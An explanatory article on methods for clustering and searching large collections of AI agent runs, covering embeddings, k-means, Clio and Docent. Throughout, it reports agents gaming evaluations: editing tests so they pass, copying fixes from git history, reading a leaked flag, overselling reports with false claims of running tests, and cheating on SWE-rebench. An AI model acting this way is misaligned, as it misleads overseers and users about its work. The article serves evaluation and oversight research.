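# Clustering and searching large collections of AI agent runs

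## What it means to cluster and search agent runs

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop. It writes a message, calls a tool such as a command line or a web browser, reads the result, and continues until it submits an answer or reaches a limit. Evaluators give agents many tasks, usually several times each, and record everything the agents do in each run. Clustering and searching are two ways of learning what those records contain when there are too many to read. Clustering sorts runs, or pieces of runs, into groups of similar ones without a predefined list of categories. Searching takes a phrase or a question and returns the runs that match it.

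### Runs, transcripts and steps

A run is one complete attempt by an agent at a task. Many papers use "trajectory" or "trace" instead. A transcript is the written record of a run. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a UK AI Security Institute case study of agents on cybersecurity tasks, lists a transcript's contents as the task instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, its tool calls, and what the tools returned. A collection is a set of runs analyzed together.

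A step is one unit within a run, usually a tool call with its result, but usage varies. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts each turn of the agent as one step, with one piece of reasoning and one action. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) counts messages, tool calls and tool outputs all as steps. Step counts from different papers therefore can't be compared without checking how each paper defines a step.

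Most benchmarks reduce each run to pass or fail, which hides how the agent got there. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that an agent may fix a bug by understanding it or by copying the fix from the project's version history. A failed run may likewise be due to a missing tool rather than a lack of skill, and in both cases the transcript is the only way to tell.

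A modest evaluation might have 100 tasks with 10 runs each. Many transcripts in the institute's case study had more than 10,000 words. At 10,000 words per run, the 1,000 runs would total 10 million words, or roughly 13 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one, the unit in which language models read and write). One person reading 250 words a minute would need 667 hours, about 17 working weeks. The case study was over six times larger, with 6,390 transcripts from 71 tasks, 9 models and 10 attempts. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, collected 21,730 runs with 2.5 billion tokens of model calls. That is about 115,000 tokens per run, although a person would have less to read because each call usually repeats earlier messages. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, analyzed a single run of almost 13 million tokens, about as many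 as all 1,000 runs in the hypothetical evaluation.

With enough effort, researchers can still review a fairly large collection. Zhao and colleagues had two people independently review each of 1,184 failed runs, starting from labels that a language model had drafted. But that study covered only one benchmark, and an evaluator has to repeat the work for every new model.

### Known and unknown behaviors

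Someone who already knows what to look for can check every run for it. The institute's researchers did this with refusals. They discovered the problem by reading a sample of failed transcripts, where they noticed that some models declined the task. To measure it, they then searched for a stock phrase of apology and found it in 30% of one model's transcripts.

Discovery is harder to automate because nobody can describe a behavior that nobody has noticed. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives an example from a coding benchmark where agents could find the correct fix by running "git log", a command that lists a project's past changes. When the researchers asked a language model whether one such action was suspicious, it judged the action routine. It recognized the problem only after they gave it the report that described the exploit. This is one action and one model, and a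 better prompt might have done better, but it shows that a model asked to look for "anything suspicious" can miss an exploit it hasn't been told about.

Success also has to be measured differently in the two cases. For a known behavior, an evaluator can label some runs by hand and measure how many true cases a check finds and how many of its alarms are false. For an unknown behavior, there are no such labels, so Zhong and colleagues measure how many actions a reviewer must inspect before reaching the first confirmed problem.

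### From transcripts to groups

The first step in the common pipeline for discovery is to choose a unit of analysis. Whole runs suit questions about overall strategy, but a single description of a run with several hundred steps has to leave out most of its behaviors. Single steps preserve detail without the surrounding context. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, found agents that announced a change of plan and never carried it out; neither the announcement nor any later step looks wrong by itself. Segments, which are stretches of consecutive steps, are a middle option. Pilditch and colleagues divide a run into phases of this kind, though this requires deciding where each phase ends.

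Many pipelines next use a language model to write a short summary of each unit. Summaries save space and remove detail that would otherwise determine the groups. Zhong and colleagues point out that raw actions tend to group by software project, so two agents doing the same thing in different projects end up in different groups. Their summaries describe the purpose of an action and leave out the project's vocabulary. Each summary requires a model call, and later stages cannot use anything the summary omits. Dar instead works directly on the text of the steps, which avoids these calls but leaves in long blocks of code.

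An embedding model then turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the text, so that texts with similar content lie close together. The lists are long: the default model in Hodoscope produces 3,072 numbers per summary. A usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

where the numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator multiplies their lengths. The result is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If all embeddings have length 1, the squared distance between two of them equals 2 − 2cos(*a*, *b*), so ranking pairs by distance or by cosine gives the same order.

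Clustering comes next. The simplest widely used method, k-means, splits the points into *k* groups, each around its own average point, or centroid. It tries to minimize

$$J=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{x\in C_j}\|x-\mu_j\|^2$$

where $C_j$ is a cluster and $\mu_j$ its centroid. In words, *J* is the sum of the squared distances from every point to the centroid of its cluster. The standard procedure picks *k* starting centroids, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centroid to the average of its points, and repeats until no point changes cluster. This never increases *J*, but it can stop at a grouping that is not the best one, so analysts usually try several starts.

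The analyst must also choose *k*. The lowest attainable *J* falls as *k* grows and reaches zero when every point has its own cluster, so the analyst cannot choose *k* by minimizing *J*. A common rule of thumb is to plot *J* against *k* and look for an "elbow" where the curve flattens. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) applies this rule to the answers from 98 runs of a small access-control agent and obtains five clusters, containing 58, 37, 1, 1 and 1 answers.

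HDBSCAN finds dense regions without being given the number of clusters, *k*, and leaves isolated points unassigned. It estimates how crowded each point's surroundings are from the distance to a neighbor of fixed rank, such as the fifth nearest. It then joins points through the most crowded regions first, building a tree of nested groups, and keeps the groups that persist over a wide range of densities. The analyst sets the minimum group size. *Divergent Paths* (2026) clusters agent steps this way and puts all the unassigned steps into one extra "outlier" state.

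Both methods handle rare behavior poorly. K-means assigns every point to a cluster, so a single strange run can disappear into a large ordinary one. HDBSCAN will often leave the same run among the outliers. *Semantic Feature Analysis* treats its three one-member clusters as negligible, which is reasonable when the aim is to describe typical answers, but an evaluator looking for something new would want to read those three first.

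Analysts often view the result as a projection, a two-dimensional map of the embeddings. A popular method, t-SNE, converts the distances between embeddings into probabilities that two points are neighbors, then moves the points on the map until the neighbor probabilities there resemble the original ones. Pairs that start out far apart have probabilities near zero whether they are fairly far or extremely far apart, so the method does little to preserve the difference. Points that sit together on the map are usually similar, but the distance between two well-separated groups means little, as does the area a group covers.

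To name the clusters, Dar gives a language model a small sample of steps from each one and asks for a label; *Semantic Feature Analysis* uses three examples per cluster. A name based on so few examples may not fit the rest of the cluster. In the last stage, inspection, a person reads transcripts to check the name, preferably including members that the model did not see when naming the cluster.

Some pipelines don't use embeddings. In Lu and colleagues' system, a language model attaches codes of two to five words to passages of a transcript, each with a quotation as evidence. Further model calls group the codes into categories and merge these with the categories from earlier batches, until two batches in a row add few new categories. On three benchmarks where experts had already listed the failure types, the categories covered between 74% and 91% of the experts' types, as judged by another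 language model. The quotations make the evidence for each category easier to trace than it is with a cluster of points, but a model has to read every run in the analysis.

### Six runs and two summary instructions

Six invented runs show how much depends on the summary. In each, a coding agent had to fix a bug so that a test would pass. Three bugs were in a calendar library and three in a web shop. In runs 1, 4 and 6, the agent changed the test instead of fixing the bug. The numbers in brackets are invented embeddings with only two entries. The first entry increases with mentions of calendars and the second with mentions of changing tests. In a real embedding, single entries rarely have such a clear meaning.

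| Run | "Describe the run in one line" | Embedding | "How did the agent get the test to pass? Leave out the project" | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calendar library, date bug, edited the test | (5, 2) | Changed the expected date in the test | (2, 5) |
| 2 | Calendar library, time-zone bug, fixed the code | (5, 1) | Corrected the time conversion in the code | (2, 1) |
| 3 | Calendar library, leap-year bug, fixed the code | (5, 1) | Corrected the date arithmetic in the code | (2, 1) |
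| 4 | Web shop, login bug, edited the test | (1, 2) | Changed the expected page in the test | (1, 5) |
| 5 | Web shop, checkout bug, fixed the code | (1, 1) | Corrected the form handling in the code | (1, 1) |
| 6 | Web shop, search bug, edited the test | (1, 2) | Deleted the page check from the test | (1, 5) |

Under the first instruction, run 1 has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with run 2, which shares its project, and 0.75 with run 4, which shares its trick. If we run k-means with *k* = 2 and start the centroids at runs 1 and 2, the first pass happens to group by behavior, with runs 1, 4 and 6 in one cluster and runs 2, 3 and 5 in the other. The centroids then move to the cluster averages, (2.33, 2) and (3.67, 1). On the second pass, run 1 is closer to the second centroid and run 5 is closer to the first, so they swap clusters. The procedure stops there, with the calendar runs in one cluster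 and the shop runs in the other. *J* is 1.33 for this grouping, compared with 21.33 for the grouping by behavior. A model that names the clusters would write something like "calendar bugs" and "web shop bugs". A reviewer could still find the edited tests by opening run 1, but the cluster names would give them no reason to look for edited tests.

Using the second instruction on the same runs swaps the similarities, to 0.75 with run 2 and 0.98 with run 4. The grouping by behavior now has a *J* of 1.33 and the grouping by project has 21.33, so the same k-means algorithm puts the three edited-test runs together.

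The second instruction did not mention editing tests, so this counts as discovery. But the instruction still focused on how each run got the test to pass. If the agent in run 3 had also deleted a user's files, neither column would show it. An analyst can try several instructions, but each one fixes in advance what kind of difference will count. The same is true outside text. *CIM-Embed* (2026), a method for clustering objects according to an instruction, gives the example of red and blue wooden cups, which belong together by material but apart by color. A later section explains why clusters so readily follow surface features.

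Researchers met this difficulty before there were agents to study. Topic models such as latent Dirichlet allocation, from 2003, treat each text as a mixture of topics and each topic as a distribution over words. Later work ran k-means on embeddings. Wang, Shang and Zhong (2023), in *Goal-Driven Explainable Clustering via Language Descriptions*, tested both approaches on 1,024 synthetic texts that varied in topic, language and style. K-means on one standard set of embeddings scored 96 out of 100 at recovering the topics but 27 at recovering the languages, which was the same score as random assignment. In their method, a language model proposed cluster descriptions for a stated goal and a second model assigned the texts to them. It scored 97 on language but only 31 on style, or 45 with stronger models. Embedding models have changed since, and *Answer is All You Need* (2024) builds the instruction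 into the embedding. In 2024, Clio applied model-written summaries to real-world AI use by summarizing conversations and clustering the summaries, and several tools for agent runs now work similarly.

### Searching a collection

Exact text search finds every place where a given string or pattern occurs. It takes almost no compute, covers the whole collection, and gives the same answer each time. Dar relies on it for tool names, error messages and the form of tool arguments, which software tends to write the same way every time. Models vary their wording more. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, searched cybersecurity transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" to find refusals. They found a few, then read transcripts and found other refusals that contained none of those words. The institute's search worked so well because one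 model kept repeating nearly the same sentence.

Embedding search compares text by meaning rather than exact wording. The analyst writes a query such as "the agent declined to continue", an embedding model converts it to a vector, and the system ranks all units by their cosine similarity to that vector. This can find refusals phrased in ways the analyst did not expect. But the ranking has no clear cutoff between matches and non-matches, so it is useful for finding examples but works poorly for counting them. Embeddings can also place "ran the tests" close to "did not run the tests", because the two share nearly all their content. Dar cites work in which plain pattern search often did better than embeddings.

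A reader model is a language model that reads a transcript and answers a question about it. The question may come with a rubric, a written description of what counts as the behavior in question. Docent, which answers plain-language questions about runs, uses reader models. A reader model can connect events that are far apart in a transcript, such as an agent's promise to run the tests and its false claim of success in the final report. It also takes more compute than the alternatives. Answering one question about the 1,000 runs in the evaluation above requires reading about 13 million tokens, and revising the question requires reading them all again.

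Its answers need checking too. The institute had a model label messages from a subset of its transcripts. For three of the nine models, it judged that between 20% and 60% of messages on unsolved tasks matched statements such as "the task can't be solved with the information provided". The researchers say they accepted these labels as accurate for the sake of readability. Labeling a sample by hand would have shown how many of those messages were an agent giving up and how many only reported an obstacle before the agent tried something else.

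## Clio, which clusters summaries of conversations

Anthropic built Clio to learn how people use its assistant, Claude, without having employees read the conversations. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe in *Clio*, a language model summarizes each conversation, an embedding model and k-means group the summaries, and another language model names the groups. They credit earlier tools that did much the same with other kinds of text. But they applied the idea to millions of conversations with a major assistant and published most of their prompts.

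### From conversations to a tree of named clusters

A facet is one attribute of a conversation. Software computes some facets, such as the number of turns. A language model supplies others by answering a question about the conversation, such as "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" The model answers in at most two sentences and leaves out names and other identifying details. A conversation can have many facets, but Clio uses only one to form the clusters. An analyst who has clustered by request can color the clusters by language, or by how often Claude refused.

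An embedding model turns each answer into 768 numbers, and k-means groups the results. Tamkin and colleagues found that k-means worked surprisingly well even though conversations form a continuum rather than separate clumps. The borders between neighboring clusters are partly arbitrary, so two clusters may describe the same kind of conversation. The number of clusters grows with the dataset and can reach many thousands. Anthropic keeps the exact numbers of clusters secret because people who coordinate abuse across accounts could use them to work out how much activity would go unnoticed. As a result, outsiders can't reproduce the clusters exactly.

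To name a cluster, a language model reads 50 randomly chosen summaries from inside it and the 50 summaries outside it that are closest to its centroid. The outside summaries are included so that the model can choose a name that distinguishes the cluster from its neighbors. For example, a model that saw only requests for help with algebra might choose "homework help", which would also fit neighboring clusters on history and chemistry.

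Nobody can browse thousands of names in a flat list, so Clio arranges them in a tree. It embeds the name and description of each cluster and uses k-means to sort the clusters into neighborhoods of about 40, few enough for a language model to read together. The model proposes broader categories for each neighborhood and merges duplicates across neighborhoods. It then assigns every cluster to the best-fitting category and renames each category to match its contents. Clio repeats the procedure on the new categories until it reaches the desired number at the top. The target size of each level follows from

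$$\frac{n_l}{n_{l-1}}=\left(\frac{n_{\text{top}}}{n_{\text{base}}}\right)^{1/(L-1)}$$

where $n_l$ is the number of clusters at level *l* and *L* is the number of levels. With 1,000 clusters at the bottom, 10 at the top and three levels, the ratio is 0.1, so the middle level has about 100.

Names become vaguer toward the top of the tree. Tamkin and colleagues give examples from WildChat, a public collection of chats. Two of them start far apart and end up in the same category:

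| Level | A question about what is real | A question about training a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Discuss deep philosophical and existential questions about reality and life | Provide technical guidance on large language model development and implementation |
| Intermediate | Explain and discuss philosophical concepts and existential questions | Implement and explain machine learning algorithms and models |
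| Top | Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields | Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields |

The top category's name would fit almost any request for information, so an analyst who opened only the categories with interesting names would probably skip it and miss anything unusual underneath.

Clio also has four privacy filters. The models that summarize conversations and name clusters are both instructed to omit private details. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts, and a final model removes any cluster whose description still contains private information. On a sample of 5,000 conversations, an automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) later showed, on a local copy of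 Clio, that an outsider who plants conversations in the data can defeat these filters and extract private information.

Benchmark runs usually involve no users whose privacy needs protecting, so people evaluating agents on them can drop Clio's privacy filters. This makes unusual runs easier to find, because a minimum cluster size removes small groups of them. Anthropic also turns off the size limits and the final audit when it uses Clio for safety investigations.

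### A test with known topics

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations in 15 languages. They chose 20 broad topics, such as financial planning, and had Claude generate narrower topics and then the conversations. Clio summarized and clustered the conversations without access to the 20 topics. The researchers then supplied the list, and Clio assigned each cluster to one topic. This put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing, and accuracy was between 93% and 95% in every language. On a second set of 19,488 conversations about 18 harmful or unethical topics, accuracy was 84%. The researchers attribute the drop partly to overlapping topics and partly to Claude's evasiveness, which also lowered the quality of the synthetic conversations.

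A high score requires summaries that preserve the topic and clusters that don't mix topics, so this is good evidence that the early stages work. It is weaker evidence that Clio can discover categories, because the researchers supplied the broad ones. They also ran Clio without the list, but judged the resulting categories only qualitatively. Most were sensible, although Clio put many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues".

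The test was easy in other ways too. Each topic had almost 1,000 conversations on average, so the result doesn't show whether Clio would find a pattern that occurs five times. Ordinary embeddings also capture topics better than they capture anything else. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, k-means recovered topics almost perfectly without any summaries. The datasets differ, but clustering the raw conversations would have been a more informative baseline than random guessing. An evaluator of agent runs often knows the topic already and wants to group runs by what the agent did, which this test did not measure.

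Anthropic's reviewers also checked real conversations by hand. They judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate, and in 183 clusters they found that an average of 3% of members did not clearly belong. The most common fault in the summaries, which is especially relevant to agents, was that summaries of long conversations covering several topics sometimes omitted some of the user's requests.

### Errors in the safety classifiers

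Anthropic already used classifiers, models that flag conversations likely to break its rules. To look for the classifiers' mistakes, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning each of 500,000 conversations was, from 1 to 5. They then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures generally rose together, with a correlation of 0.71, so the researchers looked at the clusters where they diverged. Comparing whole clusters partly cancels out isolated errors but still reveals mistakes that affect a whole type of conversation.

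The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit material. They flagged 31% of the conversations in a cluster about unconstrained roleplay with sensitive themes, although some of the rest may have been harmless. They also wrongly flagged conversations about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures and about résumé advice, possibly because résumés contain so much personal information.

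This comparison assumes that Claude's ratings are correct. On 200 conversations, they had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human reviewers' ratings. That is high, but Claude can still be wrong when it disagrees with a classifier, so someone has to read examples before changing the classifier. Evaluators could use the same approach on agent runs by looking for clusters where a benchmark marks most runs as passed but a reader model rates most of them as cheating.

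Some abuse was visible only when conversations were clustered. In one case, many accounts had asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules individually, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were coordinated, and removed them. A classifier that reads one conversation at a time would probably have missed these, but it is better than Clio at catching a single example of extreme misuse, which Clio would either place in a larger cluster or discard.

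### Later uses of the method

Anthropic later used Clio for its Economic Index, a study of AI at work. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) describes a sample of about a million conversations from one week, which the company filtered for those about work. Clio's clusters also informed 3,170 of the 3,600 tasks in a test of Claude Mythos Preview's preferences, according to *Clio*, an entry in an online guide to Anthropic's report on the model. Commercial products that cluster agent traces in a similar way include LangSmith Insights Agent (LangChain's *From Traces to Insights*), Datadog's Patterns (Hoover and Cornet's *Understand production LLM behavior with Patterns in Agent Observability*), and PostHog's clustering feature (*How we built automatic clustering for LLM traces*).

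Anthropic first applied Clio to agents in October 2024, when it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. Staff clustered conversations that used this ability to look for risks they had not anticipated. By spring 2026, Anthropic had renamed the tool Anthropic Insights, and that spring it ran a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies with it. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) lists the groups as a laboratory at Stanford, another at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models. Each group had a sample of about 250,000 conversations from April and May, according to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*. METR's sample came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic presented the pilot in August 2026, and METR's study appears to be the latest published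 use of the method on agent sessions.

Anthropic has also published a privacy-preserving analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, covering October 2025 to April 2026. In these sessions, a person directs the agent and can change the request along the way. Most benchmark runs have a fixed task and no human participant, so summaries of them have to capture different information.

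### What changes with agent runs

The user's request is a poor facet for clustering benchmark runs. In an evaluation with 100 tasks and 10 runs per task, clustering by request would at best recover the 100 tasks, which the evaluator already knows. A more useful facet describes the agent's behavior, such as how it checked its work or why it stopped.

Runs are also much longer than conversations. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that Clio can process 100,000 conversations for $48.81, of which $45 is for the summaries, assuming an average of 1,000 tokens per conversation. The hypothetical evaluation in the previous section had 1,000 runs of about 13,000 tokens each. Summarizing each run once would cost about $3.50 at the same 2024 prices. Fitting 13 times as much text into a two-sentence summary without leaving out what matters is a bigger obstacle than cost.

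Much of that text is tool output. To see how it can determine the clusters, suppose that a run's embedding is a weighted average of two parts, one for the agent's purpose and one for the tool output. Each part has length 1, unrelated parts are at right angles, and the weights are the shares of the text. If tool output makes up 90% of both runs, two runs with the same purpose but unrelated output have a cosine similarity of

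$$\frac{0.1^2}{0.1^2+0.9^2}\approx 0.01$$

Two runs with unrelated purposes but the same output have a similarity of 0.99. Real embedding models don't average text this neatly, but the calculation shows why clustering raw transcripts can group runs by the log files and directory listings they contain.

A summary can leave out the logs, but sessions with several intents are still a problem. Suppose a customer asks a support agent how to set up an account, disputes a charge, and then asks for a feature that doesn't exist. A one-sentence summary might be "the user asked for help with their account". The dispute would then be missing from any cluster of billing problems, however well k-means worked. A longer summary would include the dispute, but a single embedding would still have to represent all three requests.

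### Splitting sessions into segments

One solution is to split each session into pieces and cluster those. Moda, which Y Combinator's *Moda* lists as a two-person company founded in 2025, sells analysis of agent conversations. It divides each conversation into single-topic segments because, as co-founder Mohammad Al-Rasheed says in WFTV's *Understanding AI agent behavior is the next major tech challenge*, "the filler drowns out the intent" in a long transcript. Moda has split more than 50 million conversations into about 150 million segments, or roughly three each.

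Clustering 150 million points directly can exhaust a computer's memory, so Moda first compresses them to about 1 million representative points, clusters those, and then assigns the other segments to the resulting clusters. A language model labels the clusters, which form a hierarchy as in Clio. The process takes about 90 minutes on one machine. Since each representative point stands for 150 segments on average, a behavior that occurs in only 20 segments might not get its own point. That depends on how Moda selects the points, which the article does not explain.

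In a blind review, raters found Moda's labels specific enough to act on 78% of the time, compared with 41% for random sampling. The baseline is presumably labels that a model wrote after reading randomly chosen members of each cluster. If so, the choice of examples strongly affects the label, and Clio, which also samples members at random, might benefit from choosing them differently. But these are the vendor's own figures, and the article omits who the raters were and how many labels they saw. A label can also be specific but wrong, which is discussed in the later section on how far to trust cluster names.

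Moda assigns a new segment to an existing cluster only when two checks agree. Each check alone mislabels about 5% of segments, and together they mislabel 2.3%. The article calls the checks independent, but if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 0.25% of segments (0.05 × 0.05). The higher reported rate suggests that they often fail on the same segments. Moda sets aside the segments that fail both checks and re-examines them every hour. Al-Rasheed says new complaints and malfunctions appear first among these segments.

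There is some evidence for splitting from outside the company. *LLM-Guided Lifecycle-Aware Clustering of Multi-Turn Customer Support Conversations* (2025) reports that a system which divides support chats into separate concerns more than doubled the silhouette score of its baselines. For a single point, this score is

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where *a* is the average distance to the other members of its cluster and *b* is the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. It is close to 1 when clusters are compact and far apart. Doubling a low score can still leave a low one, and compact clusters aren't necessarily useful. The system also splits clusters whose quality has declined, so segmentation may account for only part of the improvement.

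Splitting runs into segments also changes what a cluster's size measures. If an agent retries a failing command in 30 segments of one run, that run adds as many members to a cluster as 30 runs with one such segment each. Evaluators can avoid this by counting the distinct runs in each cluster. Segments also lose context from the rest of the run, which is harder to fix, though they keep more than the single steps that Taxi clusters. An evaluator could add a sentence about the task and earlier events to each segment's summary, but then every embedding would partly describe the task, and the segments might group by task again.

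## Docent, which answers plain-language questions about runs

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, released Docent in March 2025 for analyzing agent transcripts. The analyst asks a new question each time, and Docent clusters only the runs that match, whereas Clio applies the same question to every conversation and clusters all the answers. Transluce has since rebuilt Docent so that a coding agent plans and runs most of the analysis, but a reader model still reads the transcripts one at a time.

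### From a question to clustered answers

*Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang et al., 2025) describes the original workflow. The analyst loads a collection and types a question, such as whether the agent ever needed the internet but failed to connect. A reader model applies this question as a rubric to each transcript separately and writes a short description of every match. In the version Transluce's documentation covers, the analyst can first filter the collection, for example to failed runs, and can require answers in a fixed format, such as one of three labels. The answers link to the transcript passages they cite, so a person can check a match without reading the whole run.

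Docent then clusters the short descriptions. A large language model reads them and proposes categories, and a smaller model assigns each description to one. Docent adjusts the categories to minimize overlap and the number of descriptions left out. Meng and colleagues call the categories "centroids", but they are phrases written by a model, unlike the centroids in k-means, which are averages of data points.

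The analyst's question determines what the clusters are about. If an analyst asks which tools were missing, the descriptions contain the names of tools and little about the task, so the clusters are unlikely to group runs by task. The second summary instruction in the six-run example worked the same way.

Analysts who don't know exactly what they're looking for can start with a general rubric, such as "cases of cheating", and refine it after seeing the first results. Refining a rubric can take much more work than asking a question. For Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a 2026 study of 8,600 coding sessions, researchers gave a language model an informal description of each behavior, transcripts that showed it, and finished rubrics for other behaviors. The model drafted a definition, a decision procedure and worked examples, which the researchers rewrote where necessary.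 They then tested the draft on 100 random runs, read cases the reader model flagged as severe, and revised the rubric.

After several rounds, the researchers added a second model that made the best case against each severe finding and then decided whether to overturn it. They reviewed the disagreements and revised the rubric again. One of the finished rubrics covers "overselling", where an agent's report gives the user a more favorable picture of the work than the transcript supports. Admitting a gap excuses the agent only if it names the specific gap. Telling the user to get in touch about any problems doesn't excuse a false claim to have run tests.

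### Missing tools in InterCode

The best-known result from the first release concerns InterCode, a benchmark in which an agent must find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, using basic cybersecurity skills. GPT-4o found the flag in 68.6% of 395 runs, five on each of 79 tasks. Meng and colleagues had Docent cluster the reasons the agent got stuck and noticed that many involved missing tools. They then asked which tools the agent had tried and failed to use, and clustered those answers too.

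The researchers installed eight system packages and six Python packages, turned on network access, and ran the evaluation again. GPT-4o's success rate rose 9.4 points to 78%, or about 37 more solved runs. Two such evaluations would typically differ by about 3 points by chance, so the gain is unlikely to be luck. GPT-4o is an old model, but the faulty test environment could have held back newer agents too.

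The introduction to the release credits the gain to the packages alone. But at least one task required the agent to download a program, which it couldn't have done without network access. The researchers didn't test the two changes separately, so it's unknown how much of the gain came from each. Network access could also have let the agent look up answers, since the researchers found a solution to one of the tasks online. They don't report that the agent did this.

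The researchers examined by hand the eleven tasks that still failed in all five runs and found that four were broken. One had an error in its stored answer, another required finding the owner of an internet address that had since changed owners, and two required the agent to view images, which the setup did not support.

For the other seven, the researchers used a feature that resumes a run from a saved point after the analyst edits a message or adds a hint. The agent solved five of them this way, but some hints revealed more than others. In one task the agent had already found a file named "hidden", and the researchers only had to remind it to look inside. In another they suggested a tool for reading the disk and hinted that the flag might be in unused space next to a file. The first success shows that the agent was close to a solution, but the second is much weaker evidence of what it could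 have done alone.

Resuming runs also lets an analyst test a suspected cause. When Meng and colleagues searched runs of Cybench, a harder cybersecurity benchmark, for "unintended shortcuts", they found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had read a flag from a configuration file it should not have been able to see. After they removed the flag from the tool's output and resumed the run, the agent failed in ten further attempts. This is good evidence that the agent had depended on the leak, because the researchers changed nothing else.

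The researchers did a similar test on AgentHarm, which measures whether agents help with harmful requests. An agent had refused a request after seeing a file path containing the words "harmful_tools" in an error message. When the researchers shortened the path, the agent complied. They don't say how often they repeated this test, so the change could partly reflect ordinary variation between attempts.

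### Analysis plans

Search and clustering was at first the main way to use Docent. Transluce's *Welcome to Docent*, an older introduction, directed new users to it as soon as they had loaded their runs. Transluce no longer recommends the feature as a primary workflow, according to a notice at the top of the feature's page, and keeps the page for people with saved searches. The notice recommends a plugin for coding agents instead, but doesn't give a reason for the change.

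One likely reason is that a single search followed by a single clustering was too rigid. The InterCode investigation took two rounds, and the second question depended on the answer to the first. A comparison of two models may have to start with their scores instead of a search. Transluce still seems to have confidence in clustering search results, because it lists "search and cluster" among the common uses of the replacement.

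With the plugin, the analyst asks a coding agent such as Claude Code a question, and the coding agent writes a Python script to answer it. This is flexible, but according to Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026), coding agents may parse data incorrectly, make unjustified assumptions or choose examples that support a misleading story. These mistakes aren't apparent in the final report, and finding them in the coding agent's log could mean reading hundreds of lines.

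In June 2026, Transluce introduced analysis plans to make this work easier to check. A plan records every operation in the analysis. It consists of queries, which select and count data, and readings, which send text to a language model.

Queries use DQL, a restricted, read-only version of the database language SQL. Each query can cover only one collection. A query can calculate the average score of each model or list the tasks on which a new model did worse than an old one. It can also use the answers from earlier readings, for example to count how many runs a reader model flagged. Queries are fast and give the same result each time on the same data.

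The query also determines what a reading sees. Each row of its result becomes one call to the reader model. Transluce gives an example with 100 transcripts:

| Operation | What happens | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Select 100 transcripts | 0 |
| Reading | Apply the rubric to each transcript | 100 |
| Query | Combine the 100 answers into one row | 0 |
| Reading | Group the answers | 1 |

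The coding agent can add another reading that must assign each run one of the proposed category names. A query can then count the runs in each category. Proposing categories and assigning runs are separate steps, and an analyst can check each one.

For a model to group the answers in one call, they all have to fit in one prompt. At 50 tokens per answer, 1,000 answers take 50,000 tokens, which current models can read at once. A collection of 100,000 runs would produce 5 million tokens of answers, so the model would have to group the answers in batches and then merge the results. Clio avoids this limit by grouping with k-means, which is one reason it can handle so many conversations.

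Docent displays the plan in a browser before it runs the readings, so a person can approve the prompts. Afterwards, the person can open each answer and see the cited evidence. Approval is optional, though, and Transluce's documentation includes two example prompts that have the coding agent accept the plan automatically. Anyone who copies those prompts can catch mistakes in the method only after the readings have run.

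Citations are also limited to the material in a reading's own prompt. If a model groups 100 short answers, it can cite those answers but not the transcript passages that those answers cite. To verify a claim about a cluster, a person has to open the answers and then follow their citations to the transcripts.

Docent stores the result of each operation and reuses it when nothing relevant has changed. An analyst can therefore revise the last part of a plan without having the reader model reread every transcript. But identical answers from a second run of the plan are no evidence that the reader model is consistent, because Docent has only retrieved the stored answers.

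Pilditch and colleagues describe Docent as a tool for navigating transcripts interactively, in contrast to their own Transect, which applies a reusable analysis across many runs. Docent's analysis plans make the two more alike, since analysts can save a reading and reuse it on other runs.

### Looking for cheating in SWE-rebench

Transluce demonstrated analysis plans on SWE-rebench, a benchmark that tests whether agents can resolve recent issues in software projects. Staff asked Claude Code to score runs for possible cheating, and it wrote a plan with one query and one reading. The query selected 200 runs that had passed the benchmark's tests. In the reading, GPT-5.5 gave each run a suspiciousness score from 1 to 10, with an explanation and citations. Transluce says it found cases of cheating in about 15 minutes.

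The plan makes it easy to check how Claude Code chose the 200 runs, which would be hard to find in a long log. Claude Code sorted the successful runs by identifier and took the first 200, which is as good as a random sample if the identifiers are random. If it had sorted by task name instead, the sample might have covered only a few tasks, and the final report could have looked just as convincing.

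A sample of 200 can miss rare behavior. If 1% of successful runs involved a particular exploit, the sample would have a 13% chance of containing none of them (0.99^200). Because the query excluded failed runs, the results also can't show how often agents tried to cheat and failed.

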